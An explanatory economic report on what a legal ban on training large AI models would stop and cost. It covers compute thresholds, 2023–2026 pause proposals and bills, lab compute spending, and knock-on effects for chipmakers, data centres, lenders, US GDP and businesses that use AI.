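# Economic and industrial effects of banning the training of large AI models: evidence from pauses and export controls

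## What would a ban on training large AI models stop, and what would it leave running?

A ban on training large AI models would forbid developers to run the computation that creates such models, above a stated size, for a fixed time or indefinitely. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta train these models, sell access to them or give them away, and replace them with stronger ones, often within months. Proposals for a ban date from 2023 and multiplied in 2026. No government has enforced one, so economists have to infer the economic effects from narrower events, such as a company that paused its own training or a country that could no longer buy advanced chips. How well those events predict the effects of a ban depends on what the ban would stop.

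### Training and inference

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them to predict how text continues. The weights start as random values, and training sets them. The developer's computers feed text through the model in tokens (words or parts of words), compare each prediction with the actual next token, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error.

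Pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, repeats this over trillions of tokens. The resulting model writes fluently but follows instructions badly. Post-training then adapts it. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The developer then freezes the weights and deploys the model.

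Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference. Inference reads the model's weights from a file without changing them, and the chips, electricity and software it needs do not depend on anyone starting another training run. A bank's customer-service assistant or a programmer's coding tool would therefore work as usual the day after a ban.

Users would not get the next model, and the current one would slowly become outdated because its weights contain nothing about events after its training data ends. Users could still supply newer documents with a request, and developers could still improve the product without changing the weights, through better search tools, better instructions or more computing time per answer. Progress would slow by an uncertain amount, but it would not stop as soon as the law took effect.

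### Where a compute threshold falls

Banks train fraud filters and hospitals train image classifiers, and hardly anyone wants to outlaw those. A ban therefore needs a line. One candidate is a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which the rule applies. Developers estimate that number with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting arithmetic. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how each weight contributed to the error takes roughly four more. (Some models switch on only part of their weights for each token, and for those the formula counts the active part.)

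Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 after pretraining its 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, that took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶. Both laws impose duties such as risk assessment but leave the training itself legal. A ban that used the EU threshold would have covered Llama's pretraining, while one that used California's would have allowed it.

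| Activity | Approximate operations | Ban above 10²⁵ | Ban above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens | 4 × 10²⁰ | legal | legal |
| Pretraining a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁴ | legal | legal |
| Pretraining Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | illegal | legal |
| Pretraining a 1-trillion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | illegal | illegal |

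The fine-tuning row counts only the new operations. If the law also counted the original pretraining, even a small update to a model already above the limit would be illegal, including an update that repaired a safety fault. A statute would also have to say how to count reinforcement learning, because much of its computation consists of the model generating attempts, which differs from ordinary inference only in its purpose.

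Ordinary inference would not count toward a model's training total, even when it uses more computation than pretraining did, as it can for a popular model. Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so Llama 3.1 405B would match its pretraining computation after processing some 47 trillion tokens for its users.

The threshold also determines how many organisations a ban affects. An Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts commonly use as a unit of compute, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a well-run training job. Ten thousand of them reach 10²⁵ operations in about a month and need most of a year to reach 10²⁶. A threshold of 10²⁶ would mainly affect the richest companies, while 10²⁵ would also cover universities' national computing centres and mid-sized developers if they pooled enough chips for long enough. The effect of either threshold changes over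 time, because cheaper chips bring more developers up to it and better training methods let developers build more capable models beneath it. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a commentary from the American think tank, raised this as an objection, with questions about who would measure size, by what metric, and whether the rule would also cover research that makes powerful models possible with less training.

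### Four kinds of restriction

There is no legal ban to study, so the evidence has to come from voluntary pauses, limits on chip supply, and limits on access to finished models, each of which stops something different.

A voluntary pause most closely resembles a ban, since it halts training and leaves inference running. In November 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Its rivals could keep training. Anthropic had said in June that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is", and Felstead (2026) quotes and accepts this in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. A company that pauses alone risks losing customers to competitors with newer models, but under a ban, competitors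 subject to the same law could not train newer models to win those customers. A voluntary pause may therefore cost a company more than a ban would, and that company's losses are weak evidence of what a ban would cost the industry as a whole.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Such controls make compute scarce for both training and inference, but buyers can still train whatever they can on the chips they have. Under a training ban, developers would keep their chips but lose one of the main uses for them. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, is closer to the chip controls because it would halt construction of new data centres without preventing training in existing ones.

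A training ban would withhold models that nobody has yet and leave existing ones in use. Limits on access do the opposite. When a government blocks a service, a supplier withdraws it, or it breaks down, users lose a model they already use daily, while training continues elsewhere. Losing a working tool will surely hurt more in the first week, but over several years the missing improvements could be worth more than the tool was.

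The effects also depend on how long investors expect a halt to last. Data centres take years to build and pay for, so their owners and lenders care about demand well into the future. A six-week delay with a planned restart gives them little reason to cancel orders, but an indefinite ban would give them one, and could do so before it became law if they thought it likely to pass. Developers with enough warning might also rush to finish large training runs before the ban took effect, which would raise spending first and lower it later.

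| Restriction | What it stops | Coverage | Length | What firms expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal training ban | Training above the threshold | Every developer under the law | A fixed term, or until lawmakers or a regulator lift it | A long stop, or an uncertain one |
| Voluntary pause | Some or all training at one company | Narrower than a ban, because rivals continue | Days or weeks in the 2026 cases | An early restart |
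| Limit on chip supply | New purchases by certain buyers | Reaches inference too, but spares training on chips already in hand | Years | Lasting scarcity, under rules that may change |
| Limit on access to models | Use of finished models by certain people or firms | Nearly the opposite of a ban, because training continues | Hours for an outage, years for a block | Restored service, or a switch to another supplier |

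### Who has proposed what

The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The signatories did not specify a compute threshold. Tens of thousands of people signed, and according to Felstead no laboratory paused.

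Brookings raised several objections to a compulsory version. No federal or state agency had clear authority to order one. Congress has broader powers, but developers would sue immediately and could argue that the First Amendment protects their use of lawfully gathered data for training. Brookings also predicted that violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower, since data and computing power are easy to obtain and have countless legal uses. This argument about detection is much more persuasive for a low threshold than for a high one, because few organisations could assemble ten thousand H100s unnoticed, let alone run them for most of a year. An inspector who found such a cluster would still have to determine whether it was training a model or serving customers.

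The most useful Brookings objection for an economic assessment is about uncertainty as a six-month moratorium nears its end. Some people would want to extend it, others to lift it entirely, and others to adopt different rules, so companies could not plan hiring, research or products with any confidence. If this is right, even a short ban would do some of the economic harm of a long one.

The proposals of 2026 came largely from inside the industry. In early June, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, or work on the most capable models (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*). The company expected to use that option only if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead sets out the conditions: several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop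 on the same terms and check on each other, with agreement on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides.

American competition law is an obstacle to any agreement among AI developers to pause training. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts in restraint of trade, and courts ordinarily condemn a deal among competitors to limit output without considering justifications for it. Felstead points out that commitment, notification, verification and penalties for defectors would make a pause work, but would also prove that an agreement existed. A statute that required every developer to stop would largely remove the problem, because developers would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. The antitrust problem helps explain why the pauses on record are decisions by single companies.

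In a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask it to use those tools yet. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) dates the statement to July 28 or just before. It later carried 1,171 names, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

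In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which models improve, but specified that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He proposed giving evaluators employee-like access inside each company, then setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, then coordinating with authoritarian governments. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

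In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", citing the technology's benefits, the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, and his belief that developers can build it safely. His outline for legislation, as quoted by ABC News, nevertheless includes "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" where safety has not kept up. For a developer that failed this safety condition, the law would be a training ban with a built-in condition for lifting it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes another element, a speed limit on models that help to build their successors. As a small first step, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model before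 using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei also wants states to remain free to go beyond any federal law, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, so developers could face several thresholds at once.

The proposal closest to a full ban comes from Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar. Sanders's office announced it on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and the two lawmakers unveiled the bill on 23 September. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban "superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set rules. The pause has no end date. Individuals who break the law could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

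Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill's summary contains no compute threshold, which developers could check before a training run. Its coverage is therefore hard to predict, because developers cannot fully know what a model will be able to do until it exists. The bill would also forbid the deployment of superintelligent systems and have the agency supervise their destruction, so a broad reading could take finished models out of service. Casar said, however, that the bill would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

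### Opposition in Washington and the present state of the law

The US administration opposes a compulsory slowdown, mainly on the grounds that China would catch up. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump regards AI leadership as a contest between the two countries and that Congress is too divided to legislate. On 13 September, Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as exaggerated. The same day, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, rejected a moratorium because "China will overlap us" (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). Trump's adviser David Sacks did not object to voluntary pauses. He told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending that they needed permission.

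The White House instead offered a one-page accord, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. It provides for outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to possible future laws.

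No government appears to have enacted a training ban by early December 2026, though the evidence is mainly American. In June, Felstead saw no such law in prospect. The Sanders–Casar bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress when its sponsors presented it in September, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), and at the end of November Amodei was still outlining what a federal law might contain. The bill's odds may change, as Lotz reported on 30 November that the balance of power in Washington would soon shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing.

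## How much spending depends on training, and how would a halt reach chipmakers, data centres and lenders?

No company or government publishes a figure for total global spending on training AI models. Estimating it requires starting with the industry's total spending on computing hardware, narrowing that to the developers a ban would cover, and then finding the share of their computing used to make new models.

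### Total spending and the labs' share

Most of the outlay is capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that worldwide AI capital expenditure will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. That is almost 1% of gross world product, or as much as 3% of US GDP.

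Other counts are lower. Tom's Hardware gives an expected total of up to $700 billion in 2026 for the five largest American technology companies. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a paper by economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), uses an industry figure of $500 billion for the world. Definitions probably explain much of the gap. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Board, points out that company totals include much spending unrelated to AI. Servers and networking gear made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, because Amazon also owns warehouses. But company totals also leave out leased data-centre space, and companies lease more of it every year.

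Frontier AI labs use less of the world's compute than their prominence suggests. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated, in H100 equivalents, how much compute the five largest use.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
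| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians for the five labs add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, but many were still awaiting installation. If installation takes one quarter, as in Epoch AI's reference case, 16 million were running and the five labs had 38% of them. If it takes two quarters, only 12 million were running and the labs had 51%. Most of the remaining chips rank posts and advertisements, generate images, run open-weight models (which anyone can download) or serve smaller developers. A ban on frontier training would leave most of that work unaffected.

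### How a lab divides its compute

OpenAI's spending on compute has shifted toward inference. In 2024 it spent about $5 billion on research and development compute (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*) and $1.8 billion on inference, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI. Epoch AI found that the split was roughly even by 2025.

Anthropic's newer figures indicate that it depends more on activities near the target of a ban than OpenAI did a year earlier. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for future models and $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to its share-sale filing as reported in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. That would put research and training at 80% of the total. The total is doubtful, however, because EconoTimes'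 *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports a smaller sum for all compute and infrastructure from the same filing. If the smaller sum includes the $2.4 billion, research and training make up about 73%.

Only a small part of spending on research and development compute goes to the final training run, which produces the released model. Denain and Wu estimate the share at 9.6% for OpenAI, 12.3% for the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, also Chinese. The rest pays for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data and unreleased models. The sample is only three companies and the figures are from 2024 and 2025, but the pattern holds across firms whose budgets differ more than twentyfold.

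This matters for a ban with a compute threshold, since most experiments are much smaller than a final run and could stay legal. A lab would probably keep paying for them during a six-month ban, so as to be ready when the ban ended. During an indefinite ban, it would have little reason to explore methods for large models it could never train, and its research budget would shrink to work that helped smaller models or made inference cheaper.

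### A direct-demand estimate

These pieces give a rough figure for the orders that a ban would remove:

lost orders per year = capital expenditure × labs' share × training and research share × assumed cut

Multiplying $1 trillion by 45%, 60% and 90% gives about $240 billion. The $1 trillion is an estimate, and the three percentages are assumptions, some better supported than others. The 60% lies between the figures for OpenAI (half) and Anthropic (three-quarters). No data support the 90%, which assumes that a ban would end nearly all research and training purchases, including those for experiments that remained legal.

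The 45% is higher than the 38% above because the formula uses the labs' share of new purchases, which is larger than their share of existing chips when they grow faster than the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18 of every 100 operating chips at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute in a year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's stock triples, they go from 18 to 72 and the world goes from 100 to 300. The two labs then take 54 of the 200 new chips, or 27%. If the other three labs only keep pace with the world, they take another 20%, for a total of 47%. This assumes every unit of compute costs the same, which is only roughly true.

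| Case, with capital expenditure of $1 trillion | Labs' share of purchases | Training and research share | Cut | Lost orders per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 45% | 60% | 90% | $243 billion |
| Only final training runs stop | 45% | 60% | 10% | $27 billion |
| Half of the withheld money buys inference chips | 45% | 60% | 45% | $122 billion |
| Faster-growing labs that do more research | 55% | 75% | 90% | $371 billion |

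Starting from the BIS economists' $500 billion halves every result in the table. The results vary most with the size of the cut, which depends on how lawmakers write the ban and how long developers expect it to last.

The formula also ignores the chips that labs already have. On the main example's assumptions, a ban would free about 3.3 million of the labs' H100 equivalents, while only 2.5 million were serving customers, so labs could more than double their inference capacity without buying more chips. They would have had customers for some of that capacity, since Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of AI chips rose about 30% in 2026 as supply tightened. Chips moved to inference would keep earning money, reducing the loss to their owners and to the economy.

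The same move would hurt chipmakers at first. If the labs' inference needs were tripling every year, the freed chips would cover roughly nine months of that growth, and the labs would postpone inference orders as well as training orders. Chip orders could then fall by more than $240 billion in the first year and recover later. Software improvements also let existing chips do more work each year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 puts a year's growth in capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) at 4.6-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for compute. The third row of the table therefore holds only if demand for inference is strong enough to absorb the freed chips, the efficiency gains and new purchases.

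### Chip orders, foundries and memory

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so their orders reach chipmakers through cloud companies. OpenAI's main suppliers in 2026 are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If OpenAI stopped asking for new training clusters, those companies would first drop purchases they had not yet signed for, then try to postpone the rest. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI mostly use their own data centres and chips, as Epoch AI notes, so they would cut orders themselves.

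Most of the lost spending would be on hardware. As much as three-quarters of the investment in an AI data centre is spent on computing components, and most of that money goes abroad, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures that Tom's Hardware cites. Of $240 billion in lost orders, up to $180 billion would therefore be for hardware and about $60 billion for buildings, cooling and power.

Nvidia designs its chips but pays foundries, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to manufacture them. Foundries buy much of their machinery to expand. A foundry that had planned to raise output by 20% but now expects level sales would keep its output steady and cancel every machine it had ordered for the expansion. Toolmakers' orders can therefore fall further than those of the chipmakers they supply.

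Memory production is even more concentrated. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, produce about 70% of the world's DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside AI chips, according to Soto and colleagues. Aldasoro and colleagues report that five firms earned 43% of South Korea's export income in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27% two years before. They also find that South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore gained from the boom both by exporting more and because their export prices rose faster than their import prices. A halt would reverse both gains. These countries would sell fewer chips and could buy fewer imports with the income from each one, so their national income would fall by more than their real GDP, which measures only volumes.

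Falling prices would help other buyers of electronics, though, such as car makers, phone makers and offices. The BIS economists observe that AI firms have invested far more than semiconductor producers have, which left chips scarce. Baker (2026) reports in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that US prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026. A moderate fall in AI orders would ease this shortage and lower prices before idling many factories.

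### Builders, power suppliers and specialised cloud firms

Crews finish a data centre's shell before the servers are installed, so a sudden ban would come when buildings were at every stage of construction. Owners would have to choose between finishing them for inference and leaving them empty. Contractors would keep some work for a while but lose the next round of projects. They currently have few alternatives, because data centres and power generation are the only parts of US construction where spending is growing, according to *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, an analysis for the bank ING (Knightley, 2026).

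Permanent staff would face less risk, because a data centre that runs inference still needs operators, but data centres have few permanent staff. Brookings researchers found that the local benefits of a large data centre drop substantially once construction ends (cited in Bove, 2026, *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*).

Electricity suppliers are in a similar position. Existing data centres would keep using power, but suppliers would lose the new customers they had expected. A supplier that had already built a power station or grid connection for one of them would have to spread the cost over its other customers or write it off.

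Specialised cloud companies are probably the most vulnerable to a halt. Firms such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale buy AI chips, often with borrowed money, and rent them to AI developers. They have no advertising or office-software business to fall back on, and their long contracts protect them only as long as their customers can pay.

Anthropic's contracts show how large this dependence has become. Kahn reports that the company has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, of which at least $389.9 billion will go to Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft. Chip leases raise the total to as much as $750 billion. Other readings of the filing give different totals, presumably because they count different contracts. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a lower figure, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives roughly $800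 billion. Anthropic owes much of this money whether or not it uses the computers. By June, its own customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, and many can cut their use or leave at short notice.

In the first months of a ban, cloud companies would still collect rent and labs would still pay for chips they could not use for training, unless their contracts let them leave if the law changed. The loss would pass to the cloud companies only when labs renegotiated or defaulted.

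They could then look for new tenants. SpaceXAI found one in 2026, when it rented Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. But Anthropic was desperate for compute at the time. Under a ban, all the labs would have spare chips in the same month, so rents would fall.

### Why the largest companies might have more cash

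Hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres, would also lose some rent. But many could end up with more cash by cutting capital expenditure, which now uses up most of their operating profits.

Suppose a hyperscaler takes in $150 billion a year from its operations and spends $130 billion on construction and chips. Its free cash flow, the money left for shareholders and lenders, is $20 billion. After a ban, it cuts construction and chip purchases by 40%, to $78 billion, and loses $12 billion of rent from labs. Its free cash flow rises to $60 billion.

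Its reported profit would still fall. Accountants spread the cost of a chip over several years, so the company would go on recording the expense of chips it bought before the ban while collecting less for their use. It would have more cash but grow more slowly later, and shareholders could well mark the company down even as its bank balance grew. A firm with large debts and mostly AI labs as tenants would get much less relief.

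### Bondholders, banks and the labs' own money

AI companies used to pay for construction mostly with their own cash, but they have turned to borrowing as construction costs outgrew their income. Aldasoro and colleagues report that AI firms raised $243 billion from bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023. Their share of all bond sales by non-financial companies rose from about 4% to 8%. Private credit loans (made by investment funds outside the banking system) to AI-related firms grew from almost nothing in 2016 to $200 billion in 2025, about 8% of all private credit.

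Lenders' losses on this debt would depend on the borrower. Microsoft and Alphabet bondholders are owed money by companies with large profits from other businesses and, after a halt, probably more spare cash. A fund that lent to a specialised cloud firm relies on the rent from the firm's chips and on their resale value, and a ban would lower both at once. Banks are exposed where they lend to such firms directly or to the funds that do.

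Lenders who had taken losses would then charge more or lend less, including to borrowers with no connection to AI. For this reason, *What happens if the AI bubble bursts?*, by the consultancy Oliver Wyman, separates a fall in share prices alone from one that debt makes worse. S&P Global (2025) modelled the second kind, with defaults by over-indebted technology companies and a sharp cut in bank lending, and in its scenario the United States still avoids a recession. The BIS economists, who do not model a ban either, also warn that falling asset prices could tighten credit and depress investment if hopes for AI prove too high. At 8% of each market, AI debt is large enough to hurt specialised lenders badly. It could disrupt lending in general if weak borrowers owe enough of it, but the totals do not show how much they owe.

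The labs have more cash than people tend to think. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion in October 2026, and its operations generated $3.9 billion in net cash in the first half of the year. Customers paid it $16.3 billion in those six months for models that cost $2.4 billion to run. A lab in this position could survive a ban for some time on inference revenue alone, if it could get out of its training contracts.

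If it could not, $131 billion would cover little more than a quarter of the $475 billion in commitments, though these fall due over several years. New money would also be harder to raise, because investors have paid for the prospect of much better models. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core plan is to get AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. A ban would stop those rivals too, so investors would lose mainly because the whole market would be smaller.

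### Would a halt stop the US economy?

In May 2026, David Sacks, who had stepped down in March as Trump's chief AI adviser, wrote that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". He attributed 75% of first-quarter GDP growth to AI. Bove gives figures that produce about that share. Investment in information-processing equipment, software, and research and development contributed 1.52 percentage points to growth of 2%.

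That sum is too broad, since it includes payroll software and drug companies' laboratory work. More seriously, it does not subtract imports. GDP measures what a country produces. Consumption, investment, government spending and exports all include goods made in other countries, so statisticians add them up and subtract imports from the total. When a company in Virginia buys $100 million of servers from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100 million, and US GDP does not change.

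Soto and colleagues made the correction for the same quarter by adding the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracting net imports of computers and parts, scaled down to allow for machines that households buy. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), the result was 0.73 percentage points, or about a third of growth, which the government had by then revised to 2.1%. Imports had reduced the contribution by 0.45 points. The estimate is imprecise because it includes ordinary office software and power lines for factories, and omits communications equipment, some of which goes into data centres.

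Estimates for other periods differ widely, mostly because only some subtract imports. Knightley calculates that AI investment accounted for 44% to 50% of growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026 without subtracting imports, and 36% after subtracting them, which he rounds down to a third. For the first half of 2025, he cites the Harvard economist Jason Furman's figure of 92%, which doesn't subtract imports. For 2025 as a whole, the analyst Joseph Politano, quoted by Tom's Hardware, attributes only about 0.2 points of 2.2% growth to AI investment, and the chief economist of Goldman Sachs put the effect at "basically zero". Taboga (2026), at the Bank of Italy, likewise finds that imports limited the net contribution that year. By contrast, Allianz Trade's *The AI boom* (2026) estimates that AI investment supported more than half of 2025's growth.

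| Period | Source | Before subtracting imports | After subtracting imports | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Soto and colleagues | 0.75 points | 0.14 points | 0.2% |
| First quarter of 2026 | Bove, on Sacks's claim | 1.52 points | not calculated | 2.0% |
| First quarter of 2026 | Soto and colleagues | 1.18 points | 0.73 points | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Econbrowser | not given here | about zero | 4.3% |

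The total for late 2025 comes from a chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, which shows why a share of growth can mislead. AI investment contributed only a fifth as much to growth in that quarter as in the next, but its share of growth was twice as high, at about 70%, because the rest of the economy barely grew.

The latest quarter gives Sacks's argument the least support. In the third quarter of 2026 the economy grew at a rate of 4.3%, its fastest in three years, but AI spending added about as much to growth as AI imports subtracted, according to economist Menzie Chinn's Econbrowser post *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). This was partly due to timing. *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, cites analysts who estimate that imports of AI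 equipment took 1.5 points off growth, and explains that buyers were hurrying to beat a tariff due on 4 December. A company that stocks up on foreign servers in September may install them in the winter, so a single quarter is weak evidence in either direction.

An average over several quarters is better evidence, and the most reasonable reading of it is that AI investment accounted for a third of growth in the year to mid-2026. If AI investment had stayed level in the first quarter of 2026, the economy would have grown by about 1.4% instead of 2.1%. A ban could make AI investment fall. If all $240 billion of lost orders had been for American data centres, and 70% of the hardware had come from abroad, US producers would have lost about $115 billion in sales, or 0.35% of GDP. The 70% is an assumption, and the American loss would be smaller because some of the data centres are in other countries.

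Lost sales also reduce wages, which reduces sales further. Chinn expects this multiplier effect to be small for imported equipment, which has few American substitutes, and possibly larger for the construction of data centres and power stations.

Household wealth could matter as much as construction. Americans' financial assets have grown by $33 trillion since the end of 2022, partly because of AI shares. Assuming that households spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, Knightley estimates that the gains now add $144 billion a year to consumption, or 0.44% of GDP. The 1.5 cents is his own judgement, set below older estimates because rich households own most shares and spend little of what they gain. Patterson and Thakker (2025), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Do More Harm Than Good for U.S. Growth?*, used rates equivalent to 3 to 5 cents, which would at least double the effect. Chinn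 calculates in Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) that GDP growth would fall by about two-thirds of a percentage point if household wealth stopped growing in real terms during 2026.

The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* estimates that construction, equipment and consumer spending driven by share prices together add more than a percentage point to growth. Losing all of that when the economy was growing at 2% a year would be a serious slowdown. It would become a recession only if something else also went wrong, such as a credit squeeze or a share price crash far larger than the pause in wealth growth that Chinn considers.

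Some of the loss would reverse as workers and money found other uses. Baker thinks AI investment is crowding out other kinds. He reports that businesses in several parts of the country cannot find construction workers and that construction other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. He doubts the common view that AI spending caused most of the one-point rise in long-term interest rates over the past year. If he is right about the workers, a halt would let other projects go ahead. The BIS economists find less sign of crowding out. Total investment is higher in countries better prepared for AI, which suggests that AI projects have not simply displaced housing and public works. However, their comparison of 32 economies would not show a local shortage, such as one of electricians in Virginia. Even if Baker is right, other building would take time to recover, since a developer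 who shelved a block of flats in 2025 needs new permits, new loans and a buyer before hiring anyone.

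## What would businesses that use AI lose, and how would competition among AI suppliers change?

Chipmakers and builders would lose orders within months of a ban. Businesses that use AI would keep the models they already have, and their loss would grow slowly as they missed improvements they would otherwise have bought.

### Adoption and gain per use

A business's annual benefit from AI is roughly the product of two terms:

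annual benefit = adoption × gain per use

How much a business saves by using AI depends on the share of suitable work it uses AI for and how much it saves on that work. A ban would stop much of the growth in savings per use, which depend on how good the models are. Businesses could still keep extending AI to more of their work for years as they reorganised around models already on sale.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, an economic research group at the University of Pennsylvania, has published figures we can use in the formula. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) assumes that current tools save about 25% of labour costs on the tasks where businesses use them, and that the saving will grow to 40% over the coming decades. To use invented adoption figures as an example, suppose a company uses AI for 30% of its suitable work today and would use it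 for 60% later.

| Case | Adoption | Saving per use | Saving on all suitable work | Loss compared with no ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 30% | 25% | 7.5% | – |
| Later, no ban | 60% | 40% | 24% | none |
| Later, ban, same adoption | 60% | 25% | 15% | 37.5% |
| Later, ban, faster adoption | 70% | 25% | 17.5% | 27% |
| Later, ban, slower adoption | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 48% |

If adoption is the same with or without the ban, the company loses 37.5% of the later benefit but still saves twice as much as it does today. A ban could also raise or lower adoption. Buyers who had been holding out for the next model would have no reason to wait, and they would not have to retest their software every few months. But some tasks need a more reliable model before AI is worth using, and people would keep doing those tasks.

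Arnon projects that AI will raise US GDP by 3.7% by 2075. Freezing the saving at 25% would cut that gain to roughly 2.3%. Arnon also projects that the share of GDP that AI affects will rise from just under 10% to about 15%, partly because AI will become worth using for more tasks. If a ban also held that share at 10%, the US would lose 58% of the long-run gain. That estimate is too high, because the share also rises as office-based industries grow faster than the rest of the economy, which a ban would not prevent.

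Users would lose much less from a temporary ban. If the saving rose steadily from 25% to 40% over twenty years, a one-year delay would cause them to lose about 2% of their benefit in a typical year of that period. If the rise took only five years, they would lose about 9%.

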